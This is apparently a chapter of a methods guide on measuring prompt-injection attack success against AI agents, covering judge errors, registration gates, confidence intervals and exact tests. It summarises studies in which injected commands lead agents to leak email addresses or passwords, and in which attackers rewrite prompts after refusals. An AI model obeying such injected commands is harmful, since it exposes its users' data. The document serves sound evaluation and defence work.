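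### Did the judge count correctly?

Scoring can also miss a successful attack. In *FailureScope*, Saban (2026) compared a language-model judge's verdicts with a sandbox's record of what agents did in 630 runs, covering three types of attack and three models. For one type of attack, the judge reported success in 73% to 100% of runs, depending on the model, although no agent had sent any data. The judge had counted runs as successes when agents only described the malicious script or pretended to run it.

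The opposite error, missing attacks that succeeded, creates a false null result. For the other two types of attack, the judge reported no successes in 30 runs each against Claude Sonnet 4.6, while the sandbox recorded nine (30%) and four (13%). Saban stresses that this model often refused halfway through, and it did so in the other 21 and 26 runs, but the judge still missed every attack that succeeded. Saban describes the judge as unreliable for the first type of attack, and it seems to have been unreliable for this model too.

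A little algebra shows what such errors do to a comparison. Let *s* be the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and *f* the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. If the true success rate is *p*, the judge will on average report

reported rate = *sp* + *f*(1 − *p*) = *f* + (*s* − *f*)*p*.

If a judge recognises a fraction *s* of successes and miscounts a fraction *f* of failures as successes in both arms, the reported effect is (*s* − *f*) times the true effect. For example, a judge that recognises 70% of successes and miscounts 10% of failures reports a 15-point rise as 9 points. If *s* equals *f*, the reported effect is zero however large the true effect is.

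This assumes that the judge makes the same errors in both arms, but changing the model can make that false. If the changed model tends to disguise the email address it leaks, and the judge misses disguised addresses, the reported effect could vanish or even reverse.

Where possible, the researcher should score the attack by its consequences. Malla and Siby, for example, checked whether the stolen data had reached the attacker's server. Even automatic checks like this need an audit. Yin found 11 successful attacks that AgentDojo's official checks had missed, a miss rate of about 15%, and an independent reviewer confirmed all 11. An audit of only the reported successes would have found none of them, so the sample has to include trials scored as failures, from both arms. The people reading the replies shouldn't know which arm each one came from.

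### Was the attack strong enough?

An experiment can't reveal much about a change if its attack hardly ever works. In Yin's tests, the keyword filter alone let through 20% of the fixed attacks, but 83% after an attacker had seven rounds to rewrite them in response to refusals. Incidental details can also weaken an attack. Bounite and Iklassov found that an attack using a malicious tool succeeded against Llama-3.1-8B 29.5% of the time when the tool was last in the agent's list, and 48.2% of the time when it was first.

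An attack can also be too strong to reveal a difference between two setups. Against Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of Malla and Siby's attacks stole the user's password in every trial, with both single agents and teams. The success rate couldn't have been any higher for teams, so this null result doesn't show that the two are equally vulnerable. With GPT-5.4, which often resisted, the same attack succeeded in 11% of trials against single agents and 69% against teams.

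The usual remedy in experimental science is a positive control, a condition in which the effect is known to exist. If the experiment doesn't detect the effect in that condition, a null result in other conditions means little. For an attack, the control can be a model known to obey hidden commands. This tests delivery, scoring and the model's tools together, but it can't show that the attack is strong enough for a better-defended model. To test that, the researcher needs a stronger attacker, with the same number of attempts in both arms. A null result then applies only to attackers up to that strength, because failed attacks can't prove that a model is secure.

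Bounite and Iklassov also used a positive control for the analysis, creating artificial defences of known size by marking randomly chosen attacks as failures in one arm. With six runs per arm, their test detected a 3-point effect every time, while a standard test on one run per arm detected it only 29.5% of the time. This control is a good way to detect low statistical power, but it could not reveal an undelivered attack or a bad judge because they planted the effect in results that had already been scored.

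For the invented experiment, the researcher could add these gates to the registration.

| Possible fault | Check | Gate |
|---|---|---|
| The command did not reach the model | Delivery log | The model's input contains the command in every completed trial. |
| The harness failed silently | Separate outcome for trials that did not run | Rejected requests and cut-off replies count towards the existing limit of five failed trials per arm. |
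| The model could not do what the attacker wanted | Benign task | When the user openly asks for the email address, each model gives it in at least 18 of 20 trials. |
| The judge mislabelled replies | Blind audit | Two people label 50 replies from each arm and overturn the judge's label on at most two per arm. |
| The attack does not work | Positive control | The attack succeeds in at least 15 of 20 trials on a model told to obey web pages. |
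| The attack is too weak or too strong to compare the arms | Pilot | The chosen wording succeeds on the unchanged model in one to eight of its ten pilot trials. |

The exact thresholds are debatable, but the researcher has to set them before the freeze, like the rest of the plan.

### What happens when a gate fails?

When a gate fails, the researcher has no trustworthy result to test the prediction against. Li and Sreedhar (2026), in *Natural Ungrokking*, studied small language models that learn a grammatical rule during training, such as using "she" after a girl's name, and then lose it. They had registered two gates. One failed if a measurement did not meet its preconditions, and the other failed if an edit to the training data damaged abilities it should have left alone. If either gate failed, they called the prediction unscoreable and did not count it as a success or a failure. Of 42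 registered predictions, 22 passed, 12 failed and 8 were unscoreable.

At least one "unscoreable" prediction would otherwise have counted as correct. Li and Sreedhar predicted that removing part of the evidence for a rule would make the model lose the rule, and it did in all three training runs. But in two of the runs the edit also damaged unrelated abilities, so the gate cancelled the prediction.

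The stricter alternative is to count every prediction with a failed gate as a failed prediction. This holds the researcher responsible for a badly built experiment and removes any temptation to register gates so demanding that an unwelcome result is likely to fail one. It is also easy for readers to check.

An experiment that could not have shown the effect provides no evidence against the hypothesis. In security, treating its null result as evidence can be dangerous. If the invented claim "fails" because the command was never delivered, people will read the failure as evidence that the changed model is safe to release. Agent Security Bench makes the same mistake with single trials when it counts a rejected request as a stopped attack. TARE, the testing framework that Bounite and Iklassov propose, marks such trials inconclusive and reports their share beside the attack success rate. It still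 counts a trial as a failed attack if the agent ran normally but did not act, because that trial did measure the agent's response.

Leaving the prediction unscored is therefore the better rule for judging the hypothesis, as long as the total still includes unscored predictions. Li and Sreedhar were right in 22 of the 34 predictions they could score, or 65%, and in 22 of the 42 they registered, or 52%. The first figure measures their ideas more fairly, while the second better shows how much their experiments settled. Reporting both keeps most of the discipline of the stricter rule without treating a faulty measurement as a refutation. More trials may resolve a prediction that is inconclusive because its interval is too wide, but when a prediction can't be scored because a gate failed, the measurement has to be repaired.

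The gate works only if it is registered before the experiment. Almost every experiment has something odd in its logs, and a researcher who looks for a fault only after a disappointing result will usually find one. For example, the earlier result of 10 successes against 12 in 100 refutes the 15-point claim. The researcher might then notice that in 30 of the failed trials on the changed model, the reply discussed only the top half of the web page, and decide that the model hadn't really read the command. Without those trials, the changed model's rate is 12 in 70 and the interval runs from −3 to +19 points, so the result is inconclusive instead of a refutation. Nobody would have checked how much of the page each reply discussed if the attack had succeeded 30 times, so a claim protected in this way can be confirmed but never refuted.

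Researchers sometimes discover real faults too late to register a gate for them. In one of Yin's later tests, the defence kept approvals from one trial to the next, and the benchmark's set-up routine had caused it to approve the attacker's targets. Yin found the error in an audit, limited the stored approvals to a single task, reran the test and disclosed the invalid first run. Repairing and rerunning an experiment is better than excusing the old result, because the new result can still contradict the researcher's hypothesis.

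## What does a Wilson interval say about an attack success rate?

An experiment that has passed its gates yields a count for each arm, such as 10 successful attacks in 100 trials on the unchanged model, an observed rate of 10%. The claim is about the true rate, the share of attacks that would succeed if the trials continued forever. A true rate of 8% or 13% could easily have produced this count, though a rate of 40% almost certainly would not have. A Wilson interval contains the true rates that are compatible with the count, and for 10 in 100 it runs from 5.5% to 17.4%.

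### Deriving the interval from a test

The interval comes from a score test, which measures how far the observed rate lies from a hypothetical true rate *p*. If the trials are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the observed rate in *n* trials scatters around *p* with a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). About 95% of a normal distribution lies within 1.96 standard errors of its centre, so the test rejects *p* at the 0.05 level when the observed rate is further than that from *p*.

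The Wilson interval is the set of all hypothetical true rates that the test does not reject. If the true rate were 5%, the standard error with 100 trials would be 2.2 points. The observed 10% is 2.3 standard errors away, so the test rejects 5%. If the true rate were 17%, the standard error would be 3.8 points and the observed rate would be only 1.9 standard errors away, so the test does not reject 17%. *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) credits the interval to a 1927 paper by Edwin Wilson.

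Nobody has to test every rate in turn, because the two limits are the rates that lie exactly *z* = 1.96 standard errors from the observed rate *p̂*:

(*p̂* − *p*)² = *z*² *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*

This is a quadratic equation in *p*, with the solutions

*p* = [*p̂* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For 10 in 100, *p̂* is 0.1 and *z*²/*n* is 0.0384, so the equation becomes

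1.0384*p*² − 0.2384*p* + 0.01 = 0

Its solutions are (0.2384 ± 0.1237) ÷ 2.0768, which gives 0.055 and 0.174.

The interval reaches 7.4 points above the observed rate but 4.5 points below it. Between 0% and 50%, observed rates vary more when the true rate is higher, so a true rate well above 10% can produce 10 successes more easily than one equally far below. The midpoint is 11.5%, roughly the rate the researcher would get by adding two successes and two failures to the real data.

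### What the 95% refers to

Coverage is the share of repeated experiments whose intervals contain the true rate. Suppose the true rate is 10% and many researchers each run 100 trials. A researcher's Wilson interval will contain 10% if the number of successful attacks is from 5 to 15, which has a binomial probability of 93.6%. The count will be too low in 2.4% of experiments and too high in 4.0%.

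The coverage isn't exactly 95% because successes come in whole numbers. As the true rate changes, it enters or leaves the interval for a particular count, and the coverage jumps. The coverage of Wilson intervals stays fairly close to 95% except when the true rate is very near 0 or 1. Brown and his co-authors found that the coverage averaged over all true rates was excellent.

Giving a 95% probability that one particular interval contains the true rate requires a Bayesian credible interval, as Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) explain in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. A credible interval needs a prior, a distribution that describes how plausible each rate was before the data. If every rate from 0 to 1 was equally plausible beforehand, 10 successes in 100 attempts give a credible interval of about 5.6% to 17.5%. This is nearly the same as the Wilson interval, so mistaking one for the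 other does little harm here. The mistake matters more when there is good prior information. If fifty earlier experiments with the same attack had all found rates below 3%, it would be odd to be 95% sure of a rate above 5.5% because of one new count.

The interval also accounts only for random variation between trials. In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, Erdem (2026) ran four language models as automated attackers, 100 times each, against a deliberately insecure test server. An early draft reported a 42% refusal rate for one of them, Claude Sonnet 4. Erdem then audited the logs and found that all of those refusals were errors from an overloaded provider. The Wilson interval for 42 refusals in 100 trials is 33% to 52%, which excludes the correct rate of 0%.

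### The textbook interval and the exact one

Most introductory statistics books teach the Wald interval instead:

*p̂* ± *z*√(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n*)

The Wald interval differs from Wilson's only in its standard error. It uses the standard error at the observed rate for every hypothesis, while the score test behind Wilson's interval calculates a new one for each hypothetical rate. For 10 successes in 100 attempts, the Wald interval runs from 4.1% to 15.9%. It therefore includes 5%, which the score test rejects, and excludes 17%, which the score test does not reject.

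The Wald interval can make attacks look rarer than they are. If the true success rate is 10%, 5.8% of 100-trial experiments would produce a Wald interval entirely below that rate, compared with 2.4% for the Wilson interval. A developer who wants to show that an attack seldom works would therefore benefit from using the Wald interval.

The Wald interval's coverage is also erratic. Brown and colleagues calculated that with 100 trials, the nominal 95% interval covers a true rate of 10.6% in 95.2% of experiments, but a true rate of 10.7% in only 91.1%. The drop comes from experiments with exactly six successes, which occur about 4% of the time. The interval for six successes ends just above 10.65%, so it includes 10.6% but not 10.7%.

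More trials don't reliably fix this. For a true rate of 0.5%, coverage climbs slowly to 94.5% at 591 trials and then drops to 79.2% at 592, because the interval from an experiment with exactly one success no longer reaches 0.5%. Common textbook advice, such as using the formula only when at least five successes and five failures are expected, does not guarantee good coverage either.

Bowyer and co-authors confirmed the problem for evaluations of language models. They drew true success rates at random and simulated 80,000 evaluations with between 3 and 100 questions. At 100 questions, the nominal 95% Wald interval contained the true rate 92.5% of the time, and it did worse with fewer questions. They recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals for a single success rate. They don't name a number of questions above which Wald becomes safe, because that depends on the case and the better methods are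 no worse in large samples.

A 2.5-point shortfall at 100 questions is mostly minor for success rates near 50%, but attack experiments often have rates near zero, where the formula performs worst.

The Clopper-Pearson interval doesn't use the normal approximation. Its upper limit is the true rate at which a count this low or lower would have a probability of 2.5%, and its lower limit is the corresponding rate for a count this high or higher. Its coverage never falls below 95%, whatever the true rate, which is why people call it exact. This guarantee usually makes the interval wider. For 10 in 100 it runs from 4.9% to 17.6%, and for 2 in 20 from 1.2% to 31.7%, compared with 2.8% to 30.1% for Wilson. Brown and colleagues call it "wastefully conservative" unless someone insists on the guarantee.

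"Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion" (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) recommends Wilson's interval, or a Bayesian interval that performs similarly, for 40 trials or fewer. For more trials, it finds several good methods nearly interchangeable and favours the Agresti-Coull interval because it is simple. At the 95% level, the Agresti-Coull interval is roughly the Wald formula applied after adding two successes and two failures.

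Wilson's interval can be unreliable when an attack's true success rate is very low. One success in 100 attempts gives an interval from 0.18% to 5.4%. If the true rate is just below 0.18%, any success produces an interval that lies entirely above it, and coverage drops to about 84%. This error overstates the success rate, so it matters more for a claim that an attack works at least occasionally than for a claim that it hardly ever works.

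### When the attack never succeeds

With no successes, the Wald interval runs from 0% to 0%, as if the experiment had proved the attack impossible. This can easily happen in a small experiment, because an attack with a true success rate of 10% will fail in all of 20 trials about 12% of the time.

When none of *n* attacks succeed, the Wilson interval runs from 0 to *z*²/(*n* + *z*²), which is 3.84/(*n* + 3.84) at 95% confidence.

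| Trials, none successful | Wilson upper limit | Clopper-Pearson upper limit | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16.1% | 16.8% | 15.0% |
| 100 | 3.7% | 3.6% | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.3% | 1.2% | 1.0% |

At zero successes, Clopper-Pearson is no longer always the wider interval, since its upper limit falls slightly below Wilson's in the two larger experiments.

The last column uses a shortcut that Hanley and Lippman-Hand described in 1983. If an attack has a true success rate *p*, the probability that all *n* trials fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is close to 3/*n* unless *n* is very small. So if every trial fails, the true rate is probably below 3/*n*.

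The rule of three gives lower figures because it is one-sided, with the whole 5% risk of error assigned to the true rate being higher than the limit. A two-sided interval allows about 2.5% on each side, and if we set the probability of *n* failures to 2.5%, the shortcut becomes 3.7/*n*. Both limits are legitimate, but a table that includes both should label them. Suppose a company will release a model only if the attack's true rate is shown to be below 3.5%, and the attack fails 100 times in a row. The model passes under the rule of three, which gives a limit of 3%, but fails under Wilson's interval, which gives 3.7%. The registration should specify which limit counts.

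To bring the upper limit down to 1%, a researcher needs 300 failures in a row by the rule of three and 381 by Wilson's interval. Pooling runs from different models can make the limit look lower without providing that many failures for any one model. In Erdem's experiment, no model kept refusing after one reminder that the test was authorised. Zero in 400 gives an upper limit of 0.95%, but that applies to an equal mixture of the four models. Each model had only 100 runs, so the limit for each is 3.7%. One model could keep refusing after the reminder 3% of the time and the others never, and the rate for the mixture would still be only 0.75%.

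As a planning rule, Erdem also says that with 100 runs the interval extends about 10 points either way near 50% and about 3 points near 5%. The first figure is right, but the second should be about 4.5 points, because 5 successes in 100 runs give an interval from 2.2% to 11.2%.

### From two rates to one difference

The registered claim is about the difference between two arms, so judging it requires an interval for that difference. Readers often check whether the two arms' intervals overlap instead, but they can overlap even when the interval for the difference excludes zero. Suppose the attack succeeds 10 times in 100 on the unchanged model and 22 times in 100 on the changed one. The Wilson intervals, 5.5% to 17.4% and 15.0% to 31.1%, overlap, but the interval for the difference runs from 1.8 to 22.1 percentage points.

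The two intervals are separate only if the gap between the observed rates exceeds the sum of the distances from each rate to its interval limit on the side nearer the other rate. This is too strict a test for a difference, because chance would have to push one arm far up and the other far down in the same experiment to produce such a gap. If both intervals extend *w* on either side, they are separate only when the gap exceeds 2*w*, but a gap of 1.41*w* is enough for significance at the 0.05 level. Requiring separate intervals therefore amounts to testing at about the 0.006 level. This can turn real differences into null results, so it is a particularly bad criterion to use when interpreting a null result. *Performance of Cloud-Hosted Large Vision-Language Models on the Japanese National Examination*, a benchmark study, warns against treating overlap as a formal comparison.

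Comparing one arm's interval with the other arm's observed rate causes the opposite mistake. With 19 successes in 100, the changed model's interval runs from 12.5% to 27.8% and excludes the unchanged model's 10%. But that 10% is also an estimate, and the interval for the difference runs from −0.9 to +18.9 points, so there may be no difference.

The interval used for differences in the invented experiment comes from Robert Newcombe, who compared eleven methods in 1998. According to the CBU statistics Wiki, a guide from a Medical Research Council unit in Cambridge, he found that the Wald interval for a difference is biased when the difference is close to zero, as it is in a null result. He recommended a two-sample version of Wilson's interval.

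His method builds the interval from the two Wilson intervals. Write *p̂*₁ for the changed model's observed rate, with Wilson limits *l*₁ and *u*₁, and *p̂*₂, *l*₂ and *u*₂ for the unchanged model. The limits for the difference are

lower = (*p̂*₁ − *p̂*₂) − √[(*p̂*₁ − *l*₁)² + (*u*₂ − *p̂*₂)²]

upper = (*p̂*₁ − *p̂*₂) + √[(*u*₁ − *p̂*₁)² + (*p̂*₂ − *l*₂)²]

The lower limit combines how far the changed model's rate might fall with how far the unchanged model's rate might rise, and the upper limit does the reverse. The method squares these distances before adding them because the variances of random errors in independent arms add. *Improved Confidence Intervals for the Youden Index*, which applies the method to medical tests, calls it "square-and-add".

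For 12 successes against 10 in 100, the Wilson intervals are 7.0% to 19.8% and 5.5% to 17.4%. In percentage points, the calculation is

lower = 2 − √(5.0² + 7.4²) = 2 − 9.0 = −7.0

upper = 2 + √(7.8² + 4.5²) = 2 + 9.0 = +11.0

These are the −7 and +11 reported earlier. The choice of method matters most when successes are rare. If the attack never succeeds in 20 trials per arm, the Wald interval for the difference contains only zero, which would refute the 15-point claim on the basis of 40 failed attempts. Newcombe's interval runs from −16 to +16 points, so it does not refute the claim.

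Krishnamoorthy and Zhang (2015) found Newcombe's interval comparable in coverage and precision to two more elaborate methods. Bowyer and colleagues agree that it improves on Wald, but they prefer Bayesian intervals for small comparisons, partly because Newcombe's is harder to implement and missing from standard software libraries. This inconvenience seems a weak reason to avoid it, since the formula takes two lines once the Wilson limits are known, and *Newcombe hybrid score CI 2x2* provides an R function for it.

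### A hundred trials may not be a hundred

All these formulas assume independent trials. Attack experiments often break that assumption because researchers run each prompt several times to account for models' varying answers. Suppose an experiment runs 10 prompts 10 times each, and the attack succeeds in 10 of the 100 trials. The successes might be spread over all ten prompts or all come from one prompt that works every time. Wilson's formula gives 5.5% to 17.4% in both cases, although the second result depends almost entirely on whether that one prompt happened to be in the sample.

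The correlation between two runs of the same prompt, *ρ*, measures how serious this is. If *ρ* is 0, knowing that a prompt worked once doesn't help to predict whether it will work again. If *ρ* is 1, each prompt always works or always fails, and the second run is wasted. With *m* runs per prompt, each trial shares its prompt with *m* − 1 others, and each of those adds a covariance of *ρ* times the variance of a single trial. The variance of the overall success rate therefore grows by the design effect, a standard quantity in survey sampling:

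design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

The effective sample size is the number of independent trials that would give the same precision, and it equals the number of trials divided by the design effect. For 10 prompts run 10 times each with a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so the 100 trials give about as much precision as 18 independent ones.

The table shows how the Wilson interval changes as 100 trials use fewer prompts. It assumes the same correlation of 0.5 and an observed success rate of 10% throughout, and the intervals use the effective sample size in Wilson's formula.

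| Prompts × runs | Design effect | Effective sample size | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 1 | 100 | 5.5% to 17.4% |
| 50 × 2 | 1.5 | 67 | 4.8% to 19.5% |
| 20 × 5 | 3 | 33 | 3.6% to 24.6% |
| 10 × 10 | 5.5 | 18 | 2.6% to 31.3% |

Running the same prompts more times adds little information. As the number of runs per prompt grows, the effective sample size approaches the number of prompts divided by *ρ*. With ten prompts and a *ρ* of 0.5, the effective sample size cannot exceed 20 independent trials, even if the researcher runs each prompt a thousand times.

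If the 10 successes against 12 had come from ten separate prompts in each arm, each run ten times, with a correlation of 0.5 between runs of the same prompt, Newcombe's interval would extend from −21 to +25 points. The same counts would then no longer refute the 15-point claim.

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured the effect of drawing problems from fewer templates in GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems in which each template generates many variants. When a small mathematics model answered 100 problems from 100 different templates, the standard deviation of its score across samples was 2.7 percentage points. With 100 problems from only 10 templates, it was 9.2 points. Ordinary 95% intervals stayed about as wide as before and contained the model's true score only 51% of the time.

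Correlations vary widely between benchmarks. Qiu's estimate for the templates was 0.74, but for SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, the correlation between tasks from the same code repository was only about 0.04. Neither number can be assumed to hold for attacks. Repeated runs of one attack prompt are presumably highly correlated at low temperature, because the model then gives much the same reply each time.

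A result with no successes can't be used to detect this problem, because identical outcomes contain no information about whether some prompts work better than others. In Maiorano's experiment, where the phrase-matching program counted no blocked attacks, about 1,555 trials came from rewording and repeating just 45 original prompts. The upper limits of under 5% for each of the five attack categories treat those trials as independent. If the 45 prompts were spread evenly, each category would have nine, and zero in nine has an upper limit of 30%. That limit is the pessimistic extreme because it assumes every rewording behaves exactly like its original, and we can't tell from all-zero results how far the truth is from that extreme.

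The simplest remedy is to use more prompts and run each one once. The invented experiment does this with 200 different web pages, although pages copied from a few templates would bring the problem back. If repeated runs are unavoidable, a cautious researcher can average the runs of each prompt and use the number of prompts as the sample size. The Japanese examination study did this with three runs of every question, so its sample size in Wilson's formula was the number of questions, not the number of question-run pairs.

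That is safe but can be wasteful if the correlation is low. A researcher who has earlier results or a pilot can estimate *ρ* and adjust for it. Qiu widened ordinary intervals by the square root of the design effect, with *ρ* taken from separate data, and coverage on the concentrated samples rose to between 93% and 98%. The pilot needs enough source questions, since estimates from fewer than 15 were much less reliable. It also has to resemble the real experiment, because *ρ* depends on both the model and the prompts.

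Estimating the correlation from the experiment's own data works badly when there are few prompts. When Qiu resampled whole templates, a common way to allow for clustering, coverage was only 85% with 10 templates. Bowyer and colleagues found that clustered standard errors, the usual correction, also gave too little coverage in small samples. In their simulations, only a Bayesian model with a separate success rate for each cluster worked at every sample size, but it had an advantage because they had generated the data from that model.

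To compare two arms, the researcher can also run the same prompts on both models and analyse the change in each prompt's success rate. A prompt that works well on one model will often work well on the other, and taking the difference removes this shared variation. The interval of −21 to +25 points assumed separate prompts for each arm, so a paired design could give a considerably narrower interval with the same number of trials. It would need an interval designed for pairs, because Newcombe's formula for two independent arms ignores the pairing and would usually give an interval that is too wide.

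All these corrections assume that the researcher wants to know about prompts beyond those in the experiment. If the claim is only about ten particular prompts, the differences between them don't add sampling error, and many runs of each will measure their average success rate precisely. Erdem's 100 runs per model all used one prompt and one target. They provide a good deal of evidence about how consistently each model behaves in that situation, but they are a sample of only one prompt for estimating how it would behave with others.

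## When should an exact test be used, and what can it not show?

The normal approximation behind many tests is weakest when an attack succeeds only a few times. An exact test avoids the approximation by calculating the probability of every possible count. It can support the claim that a change makes some difference but, like any test of zero effect, it can't show whether the difference is as large as 15 points.

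### Fisher's exact test

Suppose the attack fails in all 20 trials on the unchanged model and succeeds in 4 of 20 on the changed one.

| | Attack succeeded | Attack failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Changed model | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| Total | 4 | 36 | 40 |

The test devised by the statistician Ronald Fisher takes the totals as given. If the change made no difference, any 4 of the 40 trials would be equally likely to be the successful ones. There are 91,390 ways to choose 4 trials from 40, and in 4,845 of them all four belong to the changed model, which is a probability of 5.3%. In general, with *n*₁ and *n*₂ trials in the two arms and *k* successes in total, the probability that *x* of the successes fall in the first arm is

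C(*n*₁, *x*) × C(*n*₂, *k* − *x*) ÷ C(*n*₁ + *n*₂, *k*)

where C(*n*, *x*) is the number of ways to choose *x* things from *n*. This is the hypergeometric distribution. A two-sided test also counts the opposite result, four successes on the unchanged model and none on the changed one. That is equally unlikely, so the p-value is 0.106. With 5 successes instead of 4, it falls to 0.047. A single reply therefore decides whether the result is significant.

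*The Envelope Layer* (Han, 2026) reports experiments with warning labels on messages that AI agents receive from other agents. One experiment checked whether a strong label interferes with ordinary work. One model completed a simple file summary in 20 of 20 runs without the label and 15 of 20 with it (p = 0.047). Four of the five failures were refusals, but the fifth was a technical failure. If that run had succeeded, the p-value would have been 0.106.

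Excluding the failed run would leave 4 failures in 19 against 0 in 20, and the p-value would then depend on how the researcher defines "two-sided". *Testing Spatial Symmetry Using Contingency Tables Based on Nearest Neighbor Relations* describes two methods. The first adds up the probabilities of all tables no more likely than the observed one, which gives 0.047 here. The second doubles the one-sided p-value, which gives 0.094. The methods agree when the arms are the same size, but excluding a few trials can make their results differ, so the registration should name the method.

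### Why Fisher's test misses real differences

With 20 trials per arm and four successes in total, Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.106 even if all four successes are in one arm. The test therefore can't reach significance at the 5% level with four or fewer successes, even if the true success rates differ. If the true success rate is 10% in both arms, 63% of experiments will have four or fewer successes. Across all possible results at that rate, the test will give a false positive in only about 1.2% of experiments, although its threshold allows 5%.

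Statisticians call such a test conservative. *Operating with Data*, a statistics guide for heart surgeons, suggests considering Fisher's test for fewer than 100 subjects or when a cell of the table is zero, and says that the test is never wrong for unpaired data. That is fair with respect to false positives, but a test that uses less than its 5% allowance misses more real effects. A researcher who hopes for a null result shouldn't get credit for choosing the test most likely to produce one.

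Part of the dispute over Fisher's test is that it treats both the number of trials and the total number of successes as fixed, while the researcher in an attack experiment chooses only the number of trials in advance. *Conditional and Unconditional Tests (and Sample Size) Based on Multiple Comparisons* puts the resulting loss of information at up to 26%. Choi, Blume and Dupont (2015), in *Elucidating the Foundations of Statistical Inference with 2 x 2 Tables*, find that the loss is often close to zero and instead blame the small number of possible results. With four successes in total, for example, there are only five ways to divide them between the arms, so the p-value moves in large jumps.

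Boschloo's test fixes only the number of trials in each arm. It takes Fisher's p-value as a measure of how extreme a result is, and calculates how often a value that low or lower would occur if both arms had the same true rate. That rate is unknown, so the test uses whichever rate gives the highest probability. For 0 in 20 against 4 in 20, the p-value falls from 0.106 to about 0.06. Boschloo's p-value can never exceed Fisher's, because Fisher's limit on false positives already holds for every possible total across the two arms. Lydersen, Fagerland and Laake (2009), in *Recommended tests for association in 2×2 tables*, report that unconditional tests, such as Boschloo's, keep false positives within the limit and generally have more power than Fisher's in small and moderate samples.

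The mid-p value is easier to compute. It adds half the probability of the observed result to the full probability of anything more extreme. For 0 against 4, the one-sided value falls from 0.053 to 0.0265, and doubling it gives a two-sided value of 0.053. Lydersen and colleagues give the example of a trial in which 1 of 34 children survived for 24 hours on a high dose of a drug and 7 of 34 on a standard dose. Fisher's two-sided p-value is 0.054 and the mid-p value is 0.030. The mid-p value doesn't guarantee that the false-positive rate stays within the 5% limit, but violations are rare and small.

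This choice of tests also lets the researcher pick a favourable one. For a table with 1 success in 10 against 5 in 10, Choi and colleagues list six p-values from standard methods, ranging from 0.049 to 0.143. Boschloo's test or the mid-p version seems better for a new experiment, but the researcher has to register it before seeing the counts. Otherwise, a researcher who gets 0.054 from Fisher's test could switch to another test because it gives a lower p-value.

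The choice of method can change the conclusion even with 100 trials per arm. With 10 successes on the unchanged model and 20 on the changed one, Newcombe's interval runs from just above zero to about 20 points, so the 15-point claim counts as confirmed under the invented registration. Fisher's test gives a p-value of about 0.07. The results differ because Fisher's test is conservative, while Newcombe's interval relies on an approximation. Without a rule that the verdict depends only on the interval, the researcher could report either result.

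### One side or two

The same comparison of 10 against 20 gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.04. A one-sided test counts only results in the predicted direction that are at least as extreme as the observed one. With equal arms, its p-value is half the two-sided one if the observed result is in the predicted direction. The registered claim predicts a direction, so a one-sided test would be legitimate if the plan had specified it.

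Choosing the direction of a one-sided test after seeing the data isn't legitimate, because a researcher who picks the side that matches the data will always get the smaller p-value. The real limit on false positives then becomes 10%, although the researcher still reports 5%. A researcher who registers a one-sided test for a rise must also accept beforehand that if the change makes the model much safer, the p-value will be near 1 and they can't report the fall as a registered finding.

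The invented registration names Fisher's test but doesn't specify whether it is one-sided or two-sided. It should be two-sided, because the verdict uses a 95% interval, which corresponds to a two-sided test at 0.05 or a one-sided test at 0.025. A one-sided test at 0.05 would be a looser standard than the interval.

### When both arms use the same prompts

Fisher's test assumes that the trials in one arm are independent of those in the other. The invented experiment meets this condition because a program randomly assigns different web pages to the two arms. Many researchers instead run each prompt on both models, which breaks this assumption and makes Fisher's test the wrong choice. Suppose 100 prompts give these results.

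| | Succeeds on changed model | Fails on changed model |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds on unchanged model | 8 | 2 |
| Fails on unchanged model | 10 | 80 |

The attack succeeds 10 times on the unchanged model and 18 times on the changed one. Fisher's test treats these as 200 unrelated trials and gives a p-value of roughly 0.15. But 88 of the prompts had the same outcome on both models and tell us nothing about which model is weaker. McNemar's exact test uses only the other 12, called discordant pairs. If the change had no effect, each would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a fair coin. The probability of 2 or fewer heads in 12 tosses is

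(1 + 12 + 66) ÷ 4,096 = 0.019

and doubling it gives a p-value of 0.039. The same counts are significant with the right test and not with the wrong one.

The exact McNemar test is conservative too. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, describe 21 children tested for a breathing problem before and after a stem cell transplant. Seven had it only afterwards and one only before, which gives an exact p-value of 0.070 and a mid-p value of 0.039. They calculated error rates in 9,595 scenarios with up to 100 pairs. The exact test's false-positive rate never rose above 3.7%, while the mid-p version's stayed below 5% in every scenario, though it isn't guaranteed to. To detect a 15-point difference with 80% power, the exact test needed 113 pairs on average and the mid-p version 104. They warn against planning a study from these averages, because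 the number of pairs needed depends heavily on the success rates. They advise against reporting the exact version at all, and their case seems good.

Attack researchers use pairing too. In *The One-Pixel of Reasoning*, Hu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tried to mislead models by adding one sentence to the evidence for a question. To find out why the attack worked, they ran it and two weakened versions on the same 100 medical and 100 security inputs, then compared the results with paired tests. Overall, the full attack succeeded 22.0 and 26.5 percentage points more often than the weakened versions. If each version had received different inputs, differences in question difficulty could have produced part of those gaps. However, McNemar's test requires exactly one pair per prompt, so ten runs of each prompt can't be counted as ten independent pairs.

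### What could the experiment have detected?

Power is the probability that a test will detect an effect of a given size. If the change raises the attack's success rate from 10% to 25%, Fisher's test with 20 trials per arm will reach significance only 14% of the time. The other 86% of experiments will give a null result even though the registered claim is true. With 100 trials per arm, the power is about 75%.

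The minimum detectable difference starts from the power instead. It is the smallest true difference that a design will detect with a chosen probability, usually 80%. For *n* trials per arm, a standard large-sample formula is

difference = 1.96 × √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)/*n*) + 0.84 × √([*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]/*n*)

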